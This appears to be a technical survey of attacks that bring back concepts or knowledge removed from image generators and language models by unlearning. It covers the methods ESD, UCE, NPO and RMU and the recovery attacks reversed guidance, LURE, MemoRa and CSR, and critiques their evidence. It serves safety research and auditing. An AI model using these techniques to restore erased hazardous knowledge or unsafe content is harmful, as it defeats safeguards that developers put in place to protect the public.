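# Recovering Removed Capabilities from Unlearned Models Without the Original Data

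## Removing a capability, and what an attacker without the data can still use

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, facts or skills. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Developers have since tried to remove copyrighted novels, the styles of living artists and knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. In image generators, removing an object, style or person is called concept erasure.

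Unlearning starts from an original model, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the examples whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples whose effect should stay. The result is called the unlearned model or, for an image generator, the erased model. A recovery attack is any procedure that brings the removed behaviour back. The simplest is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again, which requires access to that data. Data-free attacks use no examples from the forget set and rely on what remains in the model.

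### The ideal that unlearning imitates

The sure way to remove the effect of some data is to train again without it. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ yields a distribution over models rather than one fixed model. Write $D$ for the training data and $F$ for the forget set. Exact unlearning, in the definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) adopt in *Position*, must yield the same distribution as training on $D \setminus F$, the data minus the forget set. Approximate unlearning tolerates a difference. In one common version two small numbers bound it: for every set $R$ of possible models,

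$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearned model. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, nobody can tell from the weights whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining.

Few developers can afford to retrain a model on filtered data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that training the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way took 150,000 GPU-hours. The filter also missed a lot of nudity. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 of the new model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

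A model retrained without the forget set may still answer some questions about it, because it generalises from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a shape classifier trained on many circles and only a few stars, with a forget set of two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, because it has seen many others, but fails on the star. They propose calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of everything the examples represent, where the ideal is a model trained without any circles or stars. Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, keeping "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a defined set of data and using other words, such as "suppression" or "editing", for the rest. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both kinds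 of removal.

When the target is a skill or a field of knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of what should be removed. The ideal is then what *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls an oracle model, trained on the same data after perfect filtering. A comparable model that never saw the forget set can also serve as a control for attacks. If the same attack recovers as much from the control as from the unlearned model, the result is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

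### Deletion and suppression

When someone deletes a file from a hard disk, the computer removes the file's index entry and marks its space as free. The file disappears from its folder, but its contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and recovery software can often restore the file without another copy. If the owner had also overwritten the contents, the folder would look the same, but there would be nothing to restore.

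Unlearning may delete knowledge from a model or only suppress it, which means that the behaviour is gone but the knowledge behind it is still in the weights. A test made up only of questions cannot tell the two apart, because the model may fail to answer in either case. Yoon and colleagues find that most evaluations of unlearned language models only count how often the model fails to reproduce a reference answer. A model that refuses everything near the topic therefore gets an excellent score, even though a model retrained without the data might well give a partly correct answer. Recovering a capability seems to show that it was only suppressed, but researchers dispute how much recovery proves, since some attacks can put an answer into a model that never had it.

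### Hidden states and guidance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, its hidden state, and a stack of layers revises these vectors one after the other. In the account that Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give in *LUNAR*, each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

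$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \gamma_l(h_l).$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $\gamma_l$ is the layer's computation. This computation includes attention, which carries information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, where earlier research located much of a model's stored factual knowledge. A last matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

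Several attacks intervene in this chain. Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states, or removes a direction from them, while the model runs, without changing the weights. A soft prompt intervenes at the input, using vectors that are found by optimisation and need not match any word.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. At step $t$ a network takes the noisy image $z_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise, written $\epsilon(z_t, c, t)$. The sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, and the next step begins. Training drops the prompt at random from some of the examples, so the same network can also predict the noise without a prompt, $\epsilon(z_t, t)$. Guidance combines the two predictions:

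$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)].$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), who introduced the technique in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wrote it as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, which is equivalent, with $\alpha = 1 + w$. They found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. $\alpha$ can also be negative, which pushes the image away from whatever the prompt names.

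### How developers remove things

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, trains that push into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and fine-tune a second copy until its prompted prediction for the unwanted concept matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)],$$

which is the guidance formula with $\alpha = -\eta$. The developer needs only the concept's name, because the models themselves supply the training images and the targets. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt acts on the image, and suits named artistic styles. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and weakens the concept even where the prompt does not mention it. The 2023 paper held that users could not get round the erasure even with the weights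 in hand, a claim that later attacks refuted.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training loop. It solves a least-squares problem for the two cross-attention matrices that process the words of the prompt (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023). After the edit, an artist's name produces the output that the word "art" used to produce, while protected concepts keep their old outputs as nearly as possible. The calculation takes less than a minute, and the method could erase up to 100 artists at once before image quality suffered. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline for current image generators.

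For language models, the simplest method is gradient ascent, which tries to undo the learning by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this often ruins the model because the loss can rise without limit, so the updates do not shrink even after the answer is gone, and the output becomes gibberish. Many developers therefore add a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference, or GradDiff.

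Negative preference optimization (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

over the forget set. The numerator is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the denominator is the same probability in the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the outset the two agree, and the gradient equals that of gradient ascent. As the ratio falls towards zero the gradient fades out, which slows the collapse. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO specifies no answer to give instead. It only makes the old one unlikely.

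*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). During training, RMU pushes the model's hidden states at chosen layers towards a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them near their original values on retain-set text. When the model later reads forget-set text, the layers after those receive vectors that have little to do with the text.

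LUNAR also moves hidden states, but to a chosen region. Shen and colleagues average the activations for prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as a question about the capital of an imaginary country, and subtract the average for the forget set. They then retrain one matrix, usually in a single middle layer, so that forget-set activations shift by this difference into the region where the model responds that it cannot answer. Retain-set activations stay where they were.

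### The test sets

Who's Harry Potter, by Eldan and Russinovich (2023), is both a removal method and a test. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on text that replaced details of J. K. Rowling's novels with plausible substitutes, and published the model. They did not publish a complete dataset, so Chen, Xu and colleagues had a language model generate 20 trivia items to fill it out for *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Chen, Xu and colleagues also found that the results changed with the prompt format, and they consider Who's Harry Potter a poor benchmark despite its popularity.

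TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, is better controlled. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, a model trained before the dataset was published cannot already have information about them, and producing a retrained reference requires only another round of fine-tuning. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and that reference. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later studies for dropping this comparison and counting only failures to reproduce the answer.

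*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) introduced PISTOL, a dataset of questions about invented contracts, each with a short, exact answer. The version in *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) has 400 question-answer pairs about sales and employment contracts. Shen and colleagues give the example of a question about the effective date of a contract between two made-up companies, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA. The correct answer is 06-02-1998. A model retrained without the contract outputs a made-up date, 05-09-2002. The model also outputs a made-up date after gradient ascent or NPO, but after LUNAR it replies that it cannot determine the date. A user would presumably prefer LUNAR's reply, but the made-up dates are closer to what retraining produces.

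WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The forget set consists of papers and documents on the subject, never the test questions, and the usual retain set is Wikitext, a general corpus. Li and colleagues used an early form of their method, then called CUT, to lower the open model Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. WMDP does not correspond to any defined part of the training data and has no retrained reference model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP for its comparison with NPO and RMU.

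For image generators, experimenters often pick an everyday object such as a church or a golf ball, generate pictures from prompts that name it, and use a classifier to count how many show it. The count after erasure but before any attack matters as much as the count after the attack. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), the classifier still recognised a golf ball in 80% of the images after erasure with UCE, so there was hardly anything to recover.

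A convenient measure across tests is the gap recovered, which is the number of points an attack regains divided by the number unlearning removed. If a model's score drops from 65% to 30% and an attack raises it to 51%, the attack has recovered 60% of the gap.

### What the attacker holds

An attacker without the forget set may still have many other resources. In each row of the table after the first, the attacker has the unlearned model and one additional item, without the items from earlier rows.

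| What the attacker holds | Who is in this position | Recovery attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned model only, with at most the name of what is missing | Someone who downloads an open-weight model with no public earlier version | Reversed guidance; self-distillation; noise in the weights; quantization |
| Also the original model | A user of an open-weight model whose earlier version is still public | Training on the original model's outputs |
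| Also questions or other inputs | Someone who knows what to ask but not the answer | Activation steering; repeated sampling |
| Also answers, or a scorer that recognises them | An auditor, or a developer testing its own model | Soft prompts; linear probes; searches over small weight changes |
| Also unrelated data | A company that adapts the model to its own task | Fine-tuning on unrelated data |

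Self-distillation trains a model on targets computed from its own predictions. Quantization rounds the weights to save memory, and people routinely do it without intending an attack. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the hidden states. Each attack's placement is approximate because small changes to the attack can alter what it needs. For example, adding noise to the weights requires only the model, but choosing the best of a hundred noisy copies also requires a scorer.

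Experiments often give the attacker access to the original model. Llama 2, Zephyr-7B and Stable Diffusion 1.4 are all public, and so is the Who's Harry Potter model made from Llama 2. An attacker who has the original could use it directly, so repairing the unlearned copy makes practical sense mainly when the copy is newer or better in some other respect. The attack is still a useful test of the removal method when the copy has no such advantage.

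An attacker may have only the questions about the removed data, not the answers. For example, they may know that two companies signed a contract and want to find the date. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* addresses an earlier step, extracting the forgotten prompts themselves.

It is harder to say whether an attack is data-free when the attacker uses known answers. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the auditor has the unlearned model, the model before unlearning and the sentences to check, and optimises a soft prompt until a known answer comes out. Anyone who can do that already has what the developer removed, and if the answer comes from the forget set, the attack is not strictly data-free. A scorer that only marks an output right or wrong gives the attacker much less information. The attack in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative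 Models* (2023) is clearly not data-free, because it learns a new word for the erased concept from example pictures of it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data may restore an erased concept even without an attacker. For example, a firm may bring the concept back by accident when it fine-tunes an image generator on its own product photographs. Aladawi and colleagues treat such revival as a weakness common to current erasure methods.

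What an attacker can do also depends on whether they have the weights or only a chat window. Li and colleagues assumed a closed service whose users see output tokens and their scores but no hidden states. They excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, arguing that the provider can always unlearn last, just before deployment. Nearly every attack in the table needs the weights, though repeated sampling does not.

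## Reversing the guidance that erased an image concept

ESD erases a concept by training an image generator to push its pictures away from that concept whenever a prompt names it. An attacker can run similar training with the push reversed. Liu and Zhang (2025) tried this in *Erased or Dormant?* on ten everyday objects that ESD had erased. A classifier then recognised the objects in the retrained model's pictures about as often as in the original model's. The attack uses no pictures of the objects, but it needs a model to compute the training target. The result means much more if that model was the erased one rather than the original.

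### The erasing target and its reverse

Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD's target from a statement about probabilities. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, produces the image $x$, and let $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, for example a church. The erased model, with weights $\theta$, should produce images in proportion to

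$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Images that look like churches have a large denominator and become rare, and the erasing strength $\eta > 0$ controls how rare. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ with quantities that a diffusion model can estimate. The model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of a log-probability, so the result is ESD's training target, which is the original model's unprompted prediction minus $\eta$ times the concept direction. The concept direction, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)$, is the change that the prompt makes to the original model's prediction. Gandikota and colleagues amplified this direction tenfold and decoded it into a picture, which showed recognisable attributes of the style or object.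 At $\eta = 1$ the target is the prompted prediction reflected about the unprompted one.

Liu and Zhang's attack trains the erased model towards a different target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}(x_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset, t)].$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image (the same thing as $z_t$), $c$ is a prompt for the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", and $\emptyset$ is the empty prompt. The anchor $c^*$ is a related but broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building". The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. Training starts from the erased weights $\theta'$ and looks for new weights $\theta''$ that minimise

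$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t, t}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta''}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(x_t, c, t)\big\|^2,$$

the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the target. In terms of probabilities, the target describes pictures of buildings, weighted by $P(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$. ESD divides by the probability that an image shows a church, and the attack multiplies by it.

### The same targets with a single number

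Suppose that a noise prediction were a single number instead of thousands, and that positive values led to a picture of a church. The original model predicts 0 without a prompt and +1 with the prompt "church", so the concept direction is +1. With an erasing strength of 1, ESD's target is $0 - 1 \times (1 - 0) = -1$. A perfectly erased model therefore predicts −1 for "church", and we assume that it still predicts 0 without a prompt. Ordinary guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. At a common scale of 7.5, the original model's sampler uses +7.5 and the erased model's uses −7.5, which leads well away from any church.

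Now let the attacker compute the reversed target, with an anchor prediction of 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Model that supplies the difference | Sign before $\gamma$ | Target at $\gamma = 1$ | Target at $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | plus | +1 | +2 |
| Erased | plus | −1 | −2 |
| Erased | minus | +1 | +2 |

The erased model's own difference is $-1 - 0 = -1$. Adding it at $\gamma = 1$ gives a target the model already meets, so training changes nothing. At $\gamma = 2$, training moves the model further from churches. An attacker who has only the erased model must therefore subtract the difference. Adding it, as in Liu and Zhang's formula, works if the attacker takes the target from the original model.

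A perfectly erased model thus still contains the concept direction, but with its sign reversed. In this idealised case, recovery would require no training. Sampling from the erased model with a guidance scale of −7.5 gives $0 - 7.5 \times (-1) = +7.5$, the value the original model's sampler used.

In practice, erasure can be incomplete. If ESD's training stops early, the prediction for "church" might be +0.2 instead of −1. The erased model's own difference is then still positive, and adding five times that difference restores +1. The sign needed to recover the concept therefore depends on how far the erasure went, which may vary between denoising steps and between parts of the picture. The result also depends on the anchor. If "building" already has a prediction of +0.3, a target from the original model at $\gamma = 1$ comes to +1.3, so the attack can make a concept stronger than it was in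 the original model.

### Ten objects and five styles

Liu and Zhang used ESD or UCE to erase objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing the same ten object classes as Gandikota and colleagues (2023). They then ran the attack and classified the resulting pictures with a ResNet-50 image classifier. For comparison, they also attacked the erased models with DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures and ties them to a rare word. A second term in its loss keeps the model's pictures of the general category from changing. DreamBooth needs pictures of the erased object, so it is not data-free. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the object, for six of the objects, and the average for all ten.

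| Object | Original | ESD | ESD, then reversal | ESD, then DreamBooth | UCE | UCE, then reversal | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 82.25 | 1.50 | 53.00 | 75.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 36.75 | 3.00 | 31.50 | 27.50 |
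| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 95.25 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 90.50 | 15.00 |
| Tench (a fish) | 68.00 | 0.00 | 71.95 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 29.50 |
| Average of all ten | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

After ESD, the reversed target recovered 102% of the gap, slightly more than ESD had removed. The score for gas pumps was 65.75% in the original model and 80% after the attack. Undoing the erasure would not raise the score above the original, so at least part of the effect comes from reinforcing the concept.

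The erasure in this experiment was unusually thorough. In the 2023 paper, ESD-u lowered the average for the same ten classes only from 78.2% to 12.6%. Churches fell from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the training tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. Cassette players are weak evidence in either paper, since Stable Diffusion seldom drew a recognisable one even before erasure (6.75% in Liu and Zhang's test). Liu and Zhang still used them to time the attacks. The reversal took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card, and DreamBooth took about four.

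The reversal recovered 59% of the gap on the UCE models. Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03% as the average accuracy, but their table gives 48.80%. The text probably mislabels the figure, because the share of the gap recovered, calculated from the table's entries, is also 59.03%. DreamBooth did better than the reversal on the UCE models and worse on the ESD models. It also did some damage, reducing the share of recognisable golf balls from 68.5% after UCE to 15%.

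Liu and Zhang erased the styles of five painters and scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text. The average score fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD and returned to 0.217 after the reversal. For UCE, the five painters' scores average 0.211 before erasure and 0.100 after it, not the 0.245 and 0.115 printed in the table. The reversal raised the average to 0.259. DreamBooth's style scores are hard to interpret. Caravaggio scored 0.971 after ESD and DreamBooth but 0.226 in the original model, so the score cannot simply measure a return to the earlier state.

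### Which model supplied the target

The paper is unclear about where the target came from. Liu and Zhang write the erased model as $\theta'$ and the attacked model as $\theta''$, but compute the target with plain $\theta$, which earlier in the paper stands for a model before anyone perturbs its weights. On a literal reading, the target came from the original model, but they also describe the attack as drawing on noise-prediction signals inside the erased models. The paper links to no code that would settle this.

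The ESD results suggest that the original model supplied the target. Nine of the ten objects scored exactly zero after ESD, which suggests that ESD had pushed the model's predictions well away from the concept. Adding the erased model's own difference to the target would then have pushed the predictions further away, and the objects would not have come back. The erased model could have supplied the target only if its difference was still positive, or if the experiment used a minus sign that the formula does not show.

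If the original model did supply the target, the attack uses a model that can still draw churches to teach the erased one. *CRCE* (2025) describes ESD as self-distillation because a frozen copy of the model guides the copy in training. The reversal would not be self-distillation, because by then the guide and the erased model have different weights. A generator never trained on churches might also learn to draw them this way. Liu and Zhang's conclusion that the erased models kept the underlying representations largely intact would then depend on how little training the attack took. Judging that would require running the same attack on a control model never trained on churches, and they report no such control.

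If the erased model supplied the target, the same scores would be strong evidence that its weights still encode the concept. The attacker would have contributed only the concept's name, the name of a broader category and the sign of the guidance, so the appearance of a French horn must have come from the erased weights. An attacker without access to the original model could also use this version.

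Liu and Zhang also propose a formal criterion: a method has not genuinely removed a concept if a small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, gives that concept a probability above zero. But DreamBooth is designed to teach generators things they have never seen, such as the user's own dog, with a modest change to the weights. The criterion would therefore imply that the model could already generate the dog before this training. The size of the change is informative only when compared with the change needed by a control model that was never trained on the concept.

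Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, ran a similar experiment more carefully. They left the erased model's weights alone and added directions to its hidden states as it generated images, computing each direction from the original model's response to the concept. Of 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method, 40 met their criterion for recovery under at least one of two rules for choosing the layers. Under the more successful rule, the detector found the concept in 40% of the images on average. It found the concept in only 2% with random directions of the same strength and 4% with directions taken from a different concept, so the effect was specific to the concept's own directions.

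Even so, Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept survived the erasure. Their directions could produce the concept when the prompt did not mention it, and the researchers note that the model may have built the picture from information they supplied. The acceptance rates were also less stable than the main results suggest. For cats erased with UCE, the detector accepted 76% of the pictures in the first test. When Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures, it accepted 7 of 48.

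### Why UCE gave back less

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) specifies that the two cross-attention matrices UCE edits compute keys and values. The keys determine where in the picture a word has its effect, and the values determine what it contributes. UCE only gives the erased word the effect of a replacement word, whereas ESD pushes the prediction away from the concept.

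A two-dimensional example shows how ESD and UCE differ. Suppose the first coordinate points towards a church and the second towards a tree, and the original model predicts (1, 0) for "church". ESD changes this prediction to (−1, 0), while a perfect UCE edit with "tree" as the replacement changes it to (0, 1). Flipping the sign of the ESD model's difference recovers (1, 0), but flipping the UCE model's gives (0, −1), which has no church component. Because a perfect UCE edit removes the link between the word and the concept, guidance with that word cannot recover the concept in either direction, even if the rest of the network can still draw churches. A target from the original model would not have this problem.

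In most of Liu and Zhang's results, guided fine-tuning worked better where more of the concept had survived the edit, although they suggest that it has trouble where an edit changed the concept only slightly or left part of it in place. Golf balls and churches, which had survived best, returned almost to their original scores, while the tench, which had disappeared completely, only reached 4.5%. This pattern would make sense if the edited model supplied the target, because golf balls would still have some concept direction to amplify and the tench would have almost none. French horns are an exception, since they went from 2.5% to 99.25%. If the original model supplied the target, the UCE and ESD models had the same teacher, so the difference between them must come from where their training started and how long it ran.

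The lower figure does not show that UCE erases more deeply. Using directions from the original model, Shi and colleagues restored cats in 76% of pictures after UCE and 74% after ESD-x, the version of ESD that, like UCE, changes only cross-attention. They restored fire hydrants more often after UCE (92% against 69%) and trucks less often (62% against 96%). DreamBooth recovered 74% of the gap after UCE and 62% after ESD, perhaps because it trains a new word that the edit did not change.

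### Rebuilding a concept from a few pictures

An attacker who has a handful of pictures can do without the original model. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, restored several erased concepts at once with three example pictures of each. Their training loss is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_m, t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}.$$

$M$ is the number of erased concepts, $p_m$ is a prompt that names concept $m$, and $z_t$ is an example picture of that concept to which the attacker has added the noise $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the example pictures, the steps and the noise. The first part is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, which penalises the model for badly predicting the noise added to a picture. The second part, with weight $\lambda$, penalises overlap between the model's predictions for each erased concept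 and those for every other concept, so that relearning one concept, such as golf balls, does not disturb another, such as parachutes.

While the model generates an image, LURE also runs a small classifier on the unfinished picture and rejects it unless the wanted concept is the most likely one. Sun and colleagues trained this classifier on real images of the concepts, so the attack needs more data than the three examples.

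In the main experiment, UCE erased English springers, French horns, golf balls and parachutes together. ResNet-50 then recognised at most 0.2% of the pictures of any of the four. After LURE, it recognised 92%, 100%, 100% and 95.8%, about as many as for the original model. When the concepts were erased with RECE, which repeatedly finds and removes new ways of prompting a concept, LURE brought recognition back to between 79.8% and 99%. For four cartoon characters, including Snoopy and SpongeBob, the average CLIP score (here on a scale of 100) was 32.5 originally, 19.2 after UCE and 32.0 after LURE.

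The verifier accounts for part of this success. In a test with three concepts, LURE recovered 95.8% of parachutes and 69.6% of tenches with the verifier, but 78.2% and 36.2% without it. Plain joint fine-tuning on the example pictures recovered only 9.6% of springers and 13.2% of tenches. Restored pictures can also be poor even when their recognition score is good. When Sun and colleagues restored parachutes after RECE in another three-concept test, the FID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from real ones, fell only from 302 to 178. After SPEED, another editing method, it fell from 280 to 41.

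Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that some change to the weights must bring the concept back. Their argument assumes that two large matrices of second derivatives are invertible, which does not follow from the smoothness they assume for the network. The conclusion is true anyway, because subtracting the erasing edit from the weights always restores the original model, however much the edit destroyed.

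*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents MemoRa, an attack that uses the erased model to generate most of its own training pictures. MemoRa needs some pictures of the concept to start, and begins with six. It runs the denoising process backwards in the erased model to turn each picture into a noisier version, blends pairs of these, and has the erased model denoise the results. This expands the six pictures to 33. MemoRa then uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen network.

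Polowczyk and colleagues measured the gap recovered for three objects and seven erasure methods.

| Erasure method | How it removes the concept | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Trains attention layers away from the concept | 92% | 75% | 48% |
| SPM | Inserts small adapters that block the concept | 65% | 75% | 21% |
| ESD | Trains towards reversed guidance | 81% | 72% | 49% |
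| SalUn | Changes the weights most relevant to the concept | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| EraseDiff | Balances forgetting and retention in a two-level optimisation | 52% | 51% | 17% |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| ScissorHands | Changes the weights most sensitive to the concept | 0% | 2% | 0% |

They call fast recovery a sign of short-term forgetting, where the model has lost only the link between the word and the picture, and slow recovery a sign of long-term forgetting, where something else has replaced the concept. The same erasure method can seem to cause either kind, depending on the concept. After SalUn, MemoRa recovered 85% of the gap for parachutes but only 8% for nudity. With the two main erasure methods, it recovered 60% of the gap for nudity after ESD and 19% after UCE.

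A low score can also mean that the erasure damaged the whole model. On ordinary captions, the original Stable Diffusion had an FID of 17, while the ScissorHands model with nudity erased had an FID of 129 and drew almost everything badly. The corresponding AdvUnlearn model stayed at 19, so general damage doesn't explain its resistance. The reason might be that AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which MemoRa's adapter doesn't modify.

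Polowczyk and colleagues argue that MemoRa reminds a model of a concept instead of teaching it. To support this, they restored nudity using six pictures of only one sex, and detections for the other sex rose as well. The adapter had evidently done more than copy the pictures. However, the experiment didn't include a control model that had never been trained on nudity, and such a model might generalise in the same way because it too would have seen many people.

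They also treat the backwards step as evidence in its own right. When they ran a picture of an erased concept backwards and then forwards again, the ESD model reproduced it, while a model whose concept had been erased with another method, MACE, produced something different. However, *TINA+* (2026) reports that ordinary inversion of this kind can seem to find a path back to the concept even in a diffusion model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

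### What the unprompted prediction still contains

An erased concept can also survive in the prediction that a model makes without a prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, write the ideal unprompted prediction as a weighted average over all concepts $c'$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid z_t, t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t).$$

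The weight $p(c' \mid z_t, t)$ is the probability that the noisy image $z_t$ will become a picture of $c'$. The weight of "church" is tiny in pure noise but large once the outline of a steeple has appeared, and the model then continues the church without any prompt. Their experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4 supports this. They removed the prompt partway through the 50 denoising steps and found that five prompted steps could be enough for the concept to appear in the finished picture.

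ESD-x and UCE change only the layers through which the prompt acts, so they should leave most of this ability in place. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) had the original model run the first steps and the erased model finish the picture. After UCE, Van Gogh's style reappeared even when the original model ran only the first 5 of 50 steps. This is better evidence of leftover knowledge than results from training toward a target that the original model computes throughout. The early steps mainly fix the layout and the later ones the detail, so much of the brushwork probably came from the erased model, although the original model still had to start the picture.

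*TINA+* needs neither the prompt nor the original model, but it does need a picture of the concept. It uses the picture to search for starting noise from which the erased model will draw the concept, with extra constraints to exclude false paths that also exist in a random model. Lu and colleagues also tried adding noise during sampling, which needs only the erased model. Another attack, Concept Score Relearning, retrains on model outputs.

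## Retraining on the outputs of the original or the unlearned model

Liu and Zhang did not make clear which model supplied their training target. The source is clearer in several other attacks, which use the outputs of the original model, the unlearned model or both.

### The original model as teacher

Concept Score Relearning (CSR) is an attack on image generators that explicitly relies on the original model. Tae, Zhang and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, in *Concept Score Relearning* (2026). Stable Diffusion predicts the noise, while FLUX predicts a velocity that points from the clean image towards the noise. Adding a prompt changes either kind of prediction, so the same attack works on both.

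CSR begins by having the original model generate pictures of the concept from its name. The attacker adds noise to one of these pictures and runs the original model on it twice, once without a prompt and once with the concept's name $c$. Call the two predictions $u$ and $p$. Their difference, $d = p - u$, is the concept direction, and the training target is

$$\tau = u + \eta d,$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. As in Liu and Zhang's attack, training reduces the average squared error between the erased model's own prompted prediction and the target. The original model stays frozen.

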